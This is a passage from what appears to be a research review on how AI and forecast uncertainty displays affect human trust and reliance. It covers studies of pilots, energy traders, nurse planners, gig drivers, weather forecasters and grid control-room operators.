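Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the wording of a warning separately from its accuracy. Their 210 participants judged whether an AI had picked the right piece in a recorded puzzle game. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

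The researchers had placed those expressions of doubt themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to place them, the warnings coincided with errors only slightly more often than chance. Participants heeded the warnings but did not make better decisions. For a dashboard, improving the uncertainty estimate may therefore matter more than changing how it is worded or drawn.

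### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm also shows how likely the problem is to be real, which engineers call the alarm's positive predictive value. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used two on-off alarms for faulty products. The better alarm's warnings were correct 90% of the time, and the other's 70%. These percentages depend heavily on the share of products that are faulty, which was half in this experiment.

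Suppose a control room uses a detector as good as the better one, but only 1% of the intervals it checks contain a real fault. The detector still catches 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 10% of normal intervals. Because normal intervals are so common, only 8% of its alarms are true, so a label of "90% reliable" would be badly wrong.

A designer could split this alarm into two levels by adding a higher threshold that half of the real faults exceed. If the detector's readings follow normal curves, the result over 10,000 intervals is:

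| Signal | Times given | Real faults | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 1,080 | 90 | 8% |
| Weak alarm | 979 | 40 | 4% |
| Strong alarm | 101 | 50 | 49% |

An operator with a cost-loss threshold of 10% should ignore the single alarm, because responding to it every time would cost 11,800 units, compared with 10,000 for never responding. Responding only to the strong alarm would cost about 6,000. This saving comes from showing the operator how strong the evidence is, since the detector is no more accurate than before.

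Experiments with students suggest that people use graded confidence levels when advice includes them. Spain and Bliss tested a radar aid that stated one of three levels of confidence, and participants reported more targets at higher levels. LeClerc and Joslyn added the chance of freezing to a two-state recommendation about salting roads, which in effect made it graded and improved decisions.

The absence of an alarm is also informative. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes *compliance*, responding when an alarm sounds, from *reliance* in a narrower sense, assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. It measures each by comparing how much evidence of their own people require before they act with the optimal amount. An operator who waits for confirmation after every strong alarm complies too little. The grades don't help with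 reliance unless the dashboard also shows the chance of a fault when no alarm sounds, which is about 0.1% in this example.

### Cues shown only when reliance looks wrong

Users can stop noticing a confidence level that is always visible. It may also add to their workload, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, because they have to keep monitoring it. Okamura and Yamada tested a system that instead warns users only when they appear to trust it too much.

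Participants flew a simulated drone past 30 checkpoints and looked for potholes, either by eye or with the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather but only 50% reliable in bad weather. The researchers expected people to succeed more than 75% of the time by eye. An indicator always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability. The system gave a cue if a participant chose automatic inspection when inspecting by eye was better, and had done the same at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a written message or a cartoon drone with eyes, depending on the participant's group.

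Okamura and Yamada report that, among 116 participants, those who got no cue kept using automatic inspection in bad weather, despite the indicator. The cues changed people's choices, but only one of the groups with cues became significantly better at detecting potholes than the group without. A cue can therefore change reliance without clearly improving performance.

The method worked because the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and designed the images so that they could assume how well people would do. Control room staff rarely know whether the operator or the model is better at the current task, particularly in unfamiliar conditions. If the model is overconfident, the system will also give no cue when the operator most needs one. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a related method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which predicts how confidence information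 will affect a user's reliance and uses that prediction to decide whether to show it. This method has a similar weakness because it needs a good model of the user.

### From single cases to a forecast horizon

Most of these tasks were one-off classifications. The income, painting, photograph, sarcasm, blood-cell and medical-question tasks concerned facts that were already fixed. The rain and loan tasks concerned future events, but each case had one probability that was never updated. The drone task was the closest to monitoring because reliability changed during the flight, but each inspection was still a separate choice.

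These experiments cannot show how operators use confidence levels that vary with lead time. An operator may treat "80%" as equally reliable one hour and six hours ahead, which is right only if the model is calibrated at both lead times. Participants also could not wait for a better forecast, so when confidence was low they could only accept or reject the advice. On a dashboard, low confidence may be a good reason to wait, if fixing the problem later would still be acceptable.

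Forecast errors also tend to persist, unlike errors in the income task, where a mistake about one person did not make a mistake about the next more likely. If a grid model underestimates demand at 14:00, it may do the same at 15:00 and 16:00, and an operator who trusts it will repeat the error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of six studies, found that few of them measured how reliance changed after the AI made mistakes. In the one study that deliberately introduced errors, people's reliance fell less than their trust ratings did.

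Continuously updated confidence levels improved trust calibration in an experiment with pilots in simulated icing conditions, but a display can change too fast to be useful. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a prototype that showed pilots an autonomous aircraft's chance of winning a dogfight in the next 30 seconds. The aircraft's software revised its assessments several times a second, too fast for a pilot to follow, so the designers concluded that the display had to change more slowly than the software's estimates.

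## Simulator and prototype studies with professional users

The pilots in the icing experiment could act, watch what happened and then change their response, unlike participants in most studies of AI advice. Their task was also close to their real job, and few other tests of uncertainty displays with professionals are as realistic. In most of those tests, a small number of people decided from a screen or a sheet of paper whether to sell wind power, change a staff rota or approve a flight.

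### Warning pilots that an aid may be wrong

Ice makes an aircraft harder to control, but pilots have difficulty sensing how much harder. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that sensors at the time mostly detected the ice itself, and that its thickness does not reliably indicate its effect on flight. They were developing a system to estimate that effect from the aircraft's behaviour, partly with neural networks. Such a system can make mistakes, because in simulations the downdraught in a long atmospheric wave reduced the aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

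Researchers measured the effects of such mistakes in a simulator, where 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display* that showed the state of the icing, and nine had a *command display* that showed what to do about it. Pilots with either display handled the icing better than those without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest in unfamiliar icing conditions and with the command display, probably in part because a pilot who sees only an instruction has no diagnosis to compare with the aircraft's behaviour.

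Pilots need to know more than the aid's overall reliability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose pilots stall on 10% of approaches without an aid, 4% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. An aid that is right 80% of the time lowers the stall rate only from 10% to 9.2%, and one that is right less than 77% of the time raises it. If pilots could recognise and ignore the wrong advice, the 80% aid would lower the rate to 5.2%, so most of the possible benefit comes from knowing when to disregard the aid.

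McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether updated confidence gives pilots this knowledge. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. All had a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw its current confidence on a trend line.

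The group with updated confidence did better in three ways:

- They had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing.
- They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work.
- They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The third result is better evidence of trust calibration than a questionnaire would be, because the researchers could compare each pilot's estimate with the aid's real accuracy. The second result suggests that the display prevented stalls by showing pilots when the aid's confidence was low or falling, which gave them a reason to try something else. A pilot who knows only that the aid is usually right may persist with a failing response.

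The pilots also had their own evidence, since they could feel how the aircraft responded. This may explain why confidence levels improved the pilots' performance but not that of Zhang and colleagues' online workers, who mostly had trouble with the same cases as the AI.

Both groups in the experiment had the aid, so the comparison cannot show whether updated confidence made wrong advice harmless or only less harmful. It also cannot separate the effect of the current confidence level from that of the trend. Operators who act on forecasts for hours ahead would have to wait much longer than these pilots to find out whether a response had worked.

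### Adding a range to a single forecast

Wind farms stop generating when the wind is too strong, usually at around 25 metres per second. A trader who has sold a farm's full output in advance must then pay for the missing power. Möhrlen and colleagues built a wind-power game around this risk. In each case, players decided whether to sell 100% or 50% of an offshore wind farm's output. They chose once after seeing a single forecast of wind speed and power, and again after seeing percentile bands from an ensemble of 75 forecasts.

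The game used real forecasts. In one case that Möhrlen and colleagues show, the single forecast gave no clear sign of a shutdown, but the ensemble's 80% and 90% quantiles of wind speed indicated a risk that might justify selling less. The designers concentrated on such cases because they assumed that large forecast errors occur about 5% of the time but account for about 95% of the costs.

The game began at an industry workshop and then opened to the public, so its 105 players may not all have been professionals. Seeing the ensemble improved their decisions, but much more in some cases than in others. Most players said they preferred having the ensemble when deciding about extreme events, and many wanted a single best guess drawn inside the bands.

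Every player saw the single forecast and committed to a choice before seeing the bands, so the improvement does not show that bands lead to better decisions than single forecasts. Möhrlen and colleagues point out that people often revise their beliefs too little, so the game may understate the benefit of bands. It may also overstate the benefit, because some players might have improved simply by thinking about the same case again. The sizes of these two biases are unknown. The second choice also drew on both forecasts, so the game tested bands as an addition to the single forecast and not as a replacement for it.

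In one case, narrow bands may even have encouraged a mistake. Players concluded that there would be no shutdown and took a risk that turned out badly. A narrow band means that the model's forecasts agree on the wind speed, but that speed can still be unsafe. The limit in this task was also less exact than the line on the chart, because turbines respond to short gusts as well as average wind, and shutdowns can occur anywhere between about 21 and 27 metres per second.

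Suppose the forecast wind speed is 23.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.6, and errors are normal. The 90% band runs from 22.5 to 24.5, and the chance of exceeding 25 is 0.6%. But if the speed at which the farm shuts down is also uncertain, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance of a shutdown is about 38%. A trader who relied on the band would be badly misled, even though the band is correct. Similarly, if a power line's thermal limit depends on the weather, showing the limit as a fixed line on a chart omits part of the uncertainty.

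IEA Wind's *Kick-off Meeting Workstream Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022), a set of slides from an international research programme, describes a second experiment in which the designers corrected the order of the forecasts. Players faced 20 cases with single forecasts and 20 with ensemble forecasts. The software randomized the order of the two blocks for each player and shuffled the cases within them. After each choice, players rated their confidence and received feedback. If players who saw the ensemble block first did as well in it as those who saw it second, practice could not explain the result.

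In *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems*, Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues (2022) said they would present results at a conference that September, but their abstract contains none. In *Extreme Event Decision-Making in high-wind penetration Energy Systems*, Möhrlen announces first results from another version of the game, with 22 cases at a wind farm in complex terrain, but the abstract does not give them either. The first game therefore still provides the only evidence, which shows that some players switched to better decisions when they received more information.

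Pilots avoiding thunderstorms face a similar decision, and their usual radar display shows only where the rain has been. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, added the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Participants judged whether routes through past storms were safe. One group saw only the radar images. The other three also saw a probability, which Parmar simulated with different accuracy for each group.

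Parmar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Group | Brier score of the displayed probability | A calibrated forecast with about the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability | 0.17 | Always 22% or 78% |
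| Probably the best achievable soon | 0.09 | Always 10% or 90% |
| Probably out of reach | 0.04 | Always 4% or 96% |

Parmar wanted to test pilots, but of the almost 315 who opened the online experiment, only 21 took part, according to the methods section (the results section counts 23). Only two were in the group without a probability, so the pilots' results cannot show whether the probability helped them. Parmar saw no large difference between pilots and students, but with so few pilots, the study could have missed one. Parmar based the conclusions on 324 students.

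The students became better at telling safe routes from unsafe ones as the displayed probability became more accurate. Without a displayed probability, their confidence judgements had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than always saying 50%. Parmar concludes that students who saw a probability did better than this but did not make full use of the information. Nobody told them how accurate the displayed probabilities were, so they had to learn this from feedback.

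Students also made better judgements when they compared two routes than when they judged one. A grid dashboard could apply this by showing side by side the chance of an overload with and without a proposed switching action.

In this comparison, the group without a probability had no forecast at all. Some or all of the benefit might therefore have come from having a forecast, and a simple "safe" or "unsafe" might have worked as well. *Exploring General Aviation Pilots’ Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather* (Knecht, 2019) included a forecast without probabilities. Eighteen private and other non-airline pilots used three animated displays on a laptop. One showed only past radar images, another added a single forecast for the next 30 minutes, and the third added a map of probabilities instead.

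The pilots significantly preferred both forecast displays to the one with only past weather, and thought the forecasts would keep them safer. They rated the probability map slightly above the single forecast for safety, but the difference could be due to chance. They expected all three displays to take about the same mental effort and training. Opinions varied a lot, and some pilots did not prefer the forecasts. These ratings show what pilots might accept, but Knecht warns that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex things.

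Knecht also notes that a probability map can colour a larger area than the storm will cover. Software overlays several forecasts and colours each place by the share of them that predict heavy weather there. If five forecasts put a storm of 100 square kilometres in five separate places, the map colours 500 square kilometres. An earlier study suggested that pilots might react more strongly to probability maps just because the coloured area is larger. Extra caution with such a map therefore does not prove that pilots have understood the probabilities.

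### Hospital planners and a 30-day band

Ward managers in German hospitals usually plan shifts four to ten weeks ahead. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, built a prototype that forecasts the demand for care and the number of unplanned staff absences over the next 30 days. They tested it with 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or assistant managers and four registered nurses). Of the studies with professionals, this one comes closest to a dashboard that shows forecast uncertainty over time.

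Each participant used three versions of the forecast chart:

- a line
- the line with a shaded 95% band and an information button explaining that a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast
- the line and band with a second button, which opened a chart of last month's forecasts and what then happened

Participants answered questions about the late shifts on 11 days in March. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision, the share of a participant's chosen days that were correct, with recall, the share of all correct days that the participant chose.

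| Measure | Line | Line and band | Line, band and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| F1: days with the lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| F1: days with the most absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| F1: days with the least uncertain demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| F1: days with the most uncertain absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, out of 7 | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
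| Trust score | 4.97 | 4.80 | 5.00 |

Participants had little trouble finding the days that needed action, but an overview on the same screen highlighted those days. They could have answered from the overview without looking at the uncertainty band, so their high scores are weak evidence that the band did not harm decisions.

Reading the uncertainty was much harder. When asked for the most or least uncertain days, many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. On a chart for the power line, they would judge a forecast of 97% to 103% more uncertain than one of 84% to 100%, although the second range is more than twice as wide. This differs from the deterministic construal error because these participants knew that the band related to uncertainty but misread it, despite the written explanation.

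The 16 participants probably fell into two groups. Their scores averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so most of them must have been either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. About six seem to have known what to look for. A control room could use a single question to identify the operators who need training, and train only them.

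Confidence in decisions fell by about one point when the band appeared, a statistically significant drop. It is hard to say whether that was bad. In every version, people's confidence was unrelated to how well they answered the questions. A planner who feels less sure after learning that a forecast is uncertain may be reacting sensibly. But many of these planners had misread the band, and some of their doubt was about the chart, which one described as "far too much information".

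Rollwagen and colleagues also made the 95% intervals by hand to suit the questions instead of taking them from the forecasting model. The intervals therefore had no record of coverage, so nobody can say how much doubt would have been appropriate on any given day. The study can show whether people find the widest part of a band, but not whether they adjust their confidence correctly to a real model.

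Trust scores did not differ significantly between the versions, but with 16 people and standard deviations of about 1, the study could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point. The trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the drop in confidence.

The version with past performance always came last, because anyone who saw it earlier would already have known the band. Its results therefore mix the effect of last month's record with the effect of practice. Confidence recovered from 3.94 to 4.44, which could be due to chance, and one participant said that "by the third time, I was already feeling a little more confident". Participants also found more of the days with uncertain absences, the only significant difference in scores between versions. But they did slightly worse at finding the days with the least uncertain demand, which practice or a useful record should also have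 made easier.

Even those who understood the band often saw no use for it. One planner asked what to do with the uncertainty, and another said that knowing the program was uncertain was "not much use" to a shift planner. But the second planner also mentioned that it could be used to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

Suppose, for example, that being one nurse short is three times as bad as having one too many. The best plan on average then staffs for the 75% quantile of demand, because 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the forecast is five nurses with a standard deviation of 0.5, and errors are normal, the planner should cover the work of 5.3 nurses. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the planner should cover the work of 6.0, so the wider band justifies 0.7 more nurses for the same forecast. If a dashboard displayed the 75% quantile as a suggested staffing level, planners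 would not need to judge the width of a band. Rollwagen and colleagues similarly recommend linking uncertainty to a specific planning step.

The prototype also gave advice about individual shifts, such as moving a nurse from an overstaffed shift to a day off. In a separate test, participants saw six such items with short explanations and six without. On average, they accepted 4.5 items with explanations and 4.4 without, so the explanations hardly changed reliance. However, eye tracking showed that with explanations, the typical share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71% to 64%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%.

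Rollwagen and colleagues infer that participants read the explanations instead of checking the plan. This resembles the drop in link-clicking that Villavicencio and colleagues saw with a diagram of uncertain arguments. But total time spent on the plan did not reliably change, so participants may have read the explanations and still checked the plan as before. The study does not establish which items participants should have accepted, so it cannot show whether their reliance was appropriate.

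### The safety margins people add for themselves

Professionals may allow for uncertainty even if a display does not show it. When a volcano erupts, airlines must decide whether flights can safely pass near the ash, and the official forecast graphic shows only the outer edge of the cloud. For *Visualizing Volcanic Ash Forecasts*, Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2017) surveyed 25 people at a workshop in London. Sixteen were researchers, and nine worked in or with airline operations, including pilots, flight planners and staff of the aviation regulator.

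Participants decided whether to approve four flight paths, each drawn on three kinds of graphic, none of which showed uncertainty. One showed the outer edge of the ash, another showed three bands of ash concentration, and the third imitated a satellite image with six levels of concentration. The researchers told participants that aircraft could fly through medium concentrations but not high ones.

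| Flight path | Approved with the outer edge only | Approved with concentration bands | Approved with the satellite image |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 17% | 0% | 4% |
| Medium to high risk | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Low risk | 71% | 83% | 83% |

Information about concentration made people more willing to approve the safest flight and less willing to approve the most dangerous one. An airline would want this, but the percentages come from only 24 people, after the researchers excluded one who misunderstood the task. The differences in the top and bottom rows each amount to three or four people.

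The low-risk path ran through safe concentrations in every graphic, yet participants refused it in about a fifth of their decisions. Mulder and colleagues take this as a sign that people assumed the forecast could be wrong. They found stronger evidence when they asked participants to draw no-fly zones on the forecasts. In one pair of forecasts, the zones were on average about four times the size of the area with unsafe concentrations. The smallest was 31% smaller than that area, and the largest was nearly 13 times its size.

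Differences this large are a reason to show uncertainty. These people all saw the same forecasts and knew the same limit, so the zones differed because each person added a margin based on experience or temperament. A calibrated range would give them a common estimate of how wrong the forecast could be, though they might still disagree about how much risk to accept.

The ash experts became more cautious when they saw two conflicting forecasts for the same flight, even when both put the path in permitted ash concentrations. In that case, 52% approved the path, compared with 79% and 61% for the two safer paths with a single forecast. When one of the two forecasts put the path in unsafe ash, 16–20% still approved it. The students who saw two snow forecasts side by side also became more cautious when the forecasts disagreed.

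In the first task, the operations staff approved 52% of the flights and the researchers approved 38%. The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance, but the operations staff were significantly more confident. When asked what else they needed to know about a single forecast, nine of the 16 researchers mentioned uncertainty, probability, accuracy or confidence, while none of the nine operations staff did. The operations staff's answers resemble those of the ward planners who saw no use for the band.

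Operations staff may still take uncertainty into account. Four of the six people who drew zones that let aircraft pass between two areas of dense ash worked in operations, so operations staff may have been more aware than the researchers of the cost of closing airspace. The two groups also seemed to Mulder and colleagues to define "uncertainty" differently in the discussion after the survey.

### Why the studies disagree

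Updated confidence helped the instructor pilots, while the band confused many ward planners and made them less confident. Part of this disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. McGuirl and Sarter counted stalls, whereas Rollwagen and colleagues asked people to find the widest part of a band, which planners don't need to do for its own sake. The pilots might have failed a similar quiz about their trend display, and the planners might have used a band well in a task where the right answer depended on it.

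The displays also differed in how directly they related to an action. Low confidence in the icing aid meant that a pilot should pay more attention to how the aircraft was handling and be ready to change the response. The planners had no rule for responding to the width of a band three weeks ahead, so the band gave them one more thing to decide. The ash study supports this explanation. Participants' average confidence rose from 6.3 out of 10 with the outer edge to 7.1 and 7.2 with the two more detailed concentration graphics, and they had a concentration limit to apply, so the extra detail helped settle their decision.

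Practice is another likely reason. The pilots flew 28 approaches and found out within minutes whether each response had worked. Parmar's students received feedback after every decision in training, and later after every storm. The planners used each chart once and never learned what happened on the days they had studied. Their results suggest what a control room should expect in the first week after installing a band, but are a poor guide to how operators will use it after a hundred shifts.

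The studies also compared their displays with different alternatives. McGuirl and Sarter's control group knew the aid's average reliability, Parmar's had no forecast, and participants in Rollwagen and colleagues' nurse-scheduling study had the same forecast without a band. The wind-trading study compared each trader's choice with their own earlier one. "Showing uncertainty helps" therefore means something different for each study. Only the nurse-scheduling study isolates the effect of adding a band to a forecast, and it is also the one with invented intervals.

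Many of these results concern caution, which is an improvement only if the risk justifies it. To judge that, researchers need calibrated forecasts and a measure of how harmful each kind of error is. Parmar's simulated probabilities were roughly calibrated, but the task rewarded correct answers without setting separate penalties for a needless detour and a flight into a storm.

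## Field studies and interviews with people who use forecasts at work

Field studies and interviews can show how often people at work ignore a forecast, stop using the tool or go back to an older one, which a simulator session can't. They can also track trust over days or years and show what else competes for a user's attention. They are weaker evidence about causes, because staff, workload and weather may also change when a control room installs a new display, and the people who keep using a tool are mostly those who like it. To attribute a difference to the display, researchers need to compare similar users with different displays and find out what happened to those who stopped using the tool.

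### Gig drivers with an earnings forecast

Gig drivers carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber. They choose their own hours without knowing what those hours will pay. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, a paper they later revised and retitled, tested a tool that estimates earnings for each hour of the week and recommends when to drive. In the study, 51 drivers in four US cities used it in their own work for up to seven days, so a poor schedule could cost them money. They saw one of four versions:

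| Version | Earnings shown | Started | Reached day 7 | Trust before use, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Average for the week and each hour | 13 | 6 | 3.34 |
| Daily averages | Average for each day and each hour | 14 | 10 | 3.63 |
| Ranges | Average, 10th and 90th percentiles for the week and each hour | 12 | 7 | 4.18 |
| Hedged ranges | The same ranges, described as what "a driver following this schedule" earns | 12 | 11 | 3.37 |

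Before the week began, drivers shown ranges trusted the tool 0.85 points more than those shown averages and 0.82 points more than those shown hedged ranges. Each difference is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.028 and 0.037), but there are six possible comparisons among the four groups, so this is weak evidence.

During the week, trust rose about 0.10 points a day faster with ranges than with averages, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Trust also rose 0.11 points a day faster with daily averages (*p* = 0.035). Chen and colleagues dismiss the second result as practically unimportant, yet treat the first, which is slightly smaller and less certain, as a sign that ranges help maintain trust.

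Drivers who felt their earnings had matched the estimate trusted the tool more at first. In the fitted model, the difference was about 0.3 points on day 1 and close to zero by day 3 or 4. Chen and colleagues infer that trust came to depend less on accuracy. But the drivers who minded errors most may have left by then, and days when drivers earned more than predicted also counted as inaccurate.

The results for reliance are harder to interpret because the score doesn't measure whether drivers followed the schedule. Each day, drivers said whether they intended to rely on the tool more (scored 1), about the same (0) or less (−1) the next day. Anyone who failed to complete the next day's activities also scored −1. A driver who followed the schedule every day and one who never looked at it would both score 0 if they planned no change.

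Reliance scores rose faster with ranges than with averages, but this difference also fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). Trust and reliance were weakly related (correlation of about 0.3). Reliance depended more on trust over time. In the model, the reliance score fell by about 0.1 a day for a driver whose trust was 2 out of 5 and barely changed for one with average trust.

Chen and colleagues conclude that hedged wording cancelled the benefits of ranges. Apart from the difference in trust before use, their main evidence is from day 6, when the average reliance score was 0.71 with plain ranges and −0.18 with hedged ones. This was the only significant difference between any two groups on any day, and the averages appear to include only the drivers who finished the week, seven with plain ranges and eleven with hedged ones. The group with hedged ranges lost one of its 12 drivers, the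 best retention of the four groups. In the 2024 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported that hedging increased willingness to rely on the tool. Since a new analysis could reverse the finding, it is too uncertain to guide designers' choice of wording.

Dropout limits the other results too. A third of the drivers left before day 7, and the researchers could not reach them to ask why. The upward trend in average trust comes from 33 drivers who stayed, so it can't show that trust in such a tool generally grows with use. Participants also knew of Gridwise, an earnings app for drivers that helped with recruitment, before the study, and may have paid more attention to their income than most drivers do.

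Seven drivers who finished the week gave interviews. All four who had seen ranges liked them. One always earned more than the average and treated it as his lower limit. Two struggled with the low figures, and one of them said nobody would work for $4 or $5 an hour. The estimates were based on other drivers with different habits, so a range could have the right coverage across all drivers and still be wrong for each of these men. A driver who had not seen ranges predicted that people would focus on the top figure and be disappointed with $14 when the range was $12 to $18.

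Most interviewees could not recall whether their earnings had differed much from the estimates until the interviewer pressed them. Their trust therefore rested partly on impressions of accuracy, and the study can't show whether that trust was well calibrated.

### How weather forecasters come to trust AI guidance

Professional forecasters take much longer than a week to assess a new model. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters from different local offices of the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. Their median experience in the service was 16 years. In interviews of about 90 minutes, each forecaster examined one of two experimental AI products with forecasts up to 36 hours ahead. One gave the probability of severe hail, and the other gave the probabilities that a storm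 would be a supercell (a rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised.

In a survey beforehand, at least half of the forecasters called the following essential, both for learning a new tool and for using it on duty:

- comparing its predictions with observations
- knowing how well past predictions matched outcomes, and how that record compares with other guidance
- knowing the ways in which it fails
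- knowing its inputs, and being able to explore the output and see which inputs produced it

When on duty, most forecasters also wanted to compare the guidance with similar guidance for the same time, and to see how its prediction had changed between runs. Cains and colleagues think forecasters use how consistent the predictions are to judge how confident to be. If so, forecasters resemble the students in the snow experiments, who took a revised forecast as a sign of uncertainty.

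Cains and colleagues describe three overlapping phases in how forecasters come to trust a tool. Forecasters first check whether its output makes sense given what they know about the atmosphere. They then study the tool outside their forecasting shifts, including its record and its behaviour in past cases. Finally, they watch it during real weather and may begin to use it. The phases have no fixed length, but one forecaster said that using a tool once or twice wasn't enough and that it had to be "multiple cases that I've used myself".

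The forecasters were similarly cautious when they rated the product's trustworthiness. After a brief introduction, ratings ranged from 2 to 8 out of 10, and three forecasters declined to rate it because they knew too little. After everyone had read about the product's training, record and developers, ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further.

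The stated probabilities affected these judgements mainly through their past accuracy. The researchers showed how well both products' probabilities had matched outcomes, partly with reliability diagrams. Fourteen of the 16 forecasters said this made the product more trustworthy. The other two felt they didn't have enough information to interpret the statistics. One forecaster read the hail product's results correctly but doubted that reading, because models usually do badly with low-probability events. Even people who work with probabilities every day may need an explanation of a reliability diagram.

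The interviews did not test a display of how uncertain the AI was about its own probabilities. Cains and colleagues suggest a future experiment with a map of this uncertainty, to see when forecasters use less certain guidance and what they turn to when they don't.

These results don't prove that showing a record creates *appropriate* trust. Forecasters saw encouraging results, and almost everything they read raised their ratings or left them unchanged. Even information about who built the product raised trustworthiness ratings for 11 of them. A test with both a good and a bad reliability diagram would show whether forecasters respond to the quality of the record or just to its presence. The interviews also recorded what forecasters said about unfamiliar tools, not how they used them during a storm.

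Grid operators could follow a similar process, but they would need time for it. They are unlikely to study a reliability diagram if they first see it while the grid is congested. The forecasters already had more information than they could use in severe weather, and several wanted training on the AI before the season began.

### GridOptions in a transmission control room

GridOptions is one of the first AI-based decision aids in the control room of a transmission operator, which runs a high-voltage grid. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, names the Dutch transmission operator TenneT as a user. The tool recommends changes to how lines connect so that power flows around a congested one. *GridOptions Tool*, the developers' paper by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes these changes as inexpensive but largely unused, because there are too many combinations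 to search by hand.

Operators see several plans for preventing congestion within a 24-hour forecast horizon and can compare their advantages and disadvantages. The plans differ in how they trade grid security against their own complexity, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. In a related paper from TenneT, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) score switching plans on four objectives that suggest what operators weigh. These include the worst line loading if any one component fails, the number of switching actions and the time spent away from the standard layout.

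The operator decides which plan to use, if any, and carries it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify this as full human control with AI assistance. They argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, compared with giving them a single recommendation they can only accept or reject. This is plausible, but their paper is a design framework and doesn't measure reliance. Testing the claim in this deployment would require comparing similar shifts with and without the tool.

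Leyli-abadi and colleagues also say that the tool still needs uncertainty quantification and measures of its robustness and reliability, both to assess the AI properly and to support adequate trust. The first version was a standalone tool with a simple interface, and they want to combine it with other control-room software and cover more time horizons.

An invented example shows why the missing uncertainty matters when comparing plans. Plan A needs two switching actions and gives a forecast loading of 96% of a line's limit. Plan B needs five and gives 92%. With the forecast errors used for the power line throughout, the chances of an overload are:

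| Time ahead | Plan A | Plan B | Average loss that plan B avoids, if an overload costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.3% | less than 0.01% | 2.3 |
| 6 hours | 25% | 9% | 16 |

If the three extra switching actions add 5 units of work and risk, plan A is better one hour ahead and plan B is better six hours ahead. An operator who sees only the loadings and the number of actions would compare the same figures at both lead times. Operators might also mistake a set of plans for an ensemble, although the plans are different actions, not different possible futures. Four plans that all keep the line below its limit could all fail if demand is higher than forecast.

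### Barriers in control rooms

Grid operators have long found probabilistic forecasts appealing. Around 2010, a survey asked 33 grid operators in 18 countries how they used wind forecasts. Jones reports in *Strategies and Decision Support Systems for Integrating Variable Energy Resources* that they ranked ensemble forecasts and forecasts of ramps (rapid changes in wind power) among the top products for real-time operations. Most players of the wind-power game later said they also preferred to have the ensemble. In the survey, 94% also said that integrating wind power would depend on the tools in the control room, so a good forecast alone was not enough. Only about half of the companies approached replied, and those interested in wind may have been more willing to do so. The operators also may not have used the products they ranked highly.

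Recent work looks more at why operators reject recommended actions than at why they work without probabilities. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed grid layouts and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software. This shows that a plan can satisfy an algorithm and still break rules that operators apply from experience. Displaying the plan's uncertainty would not remove such an objection, and software that reported 95% confidence in a plan an operator knows to be impractical might even lose credibility.

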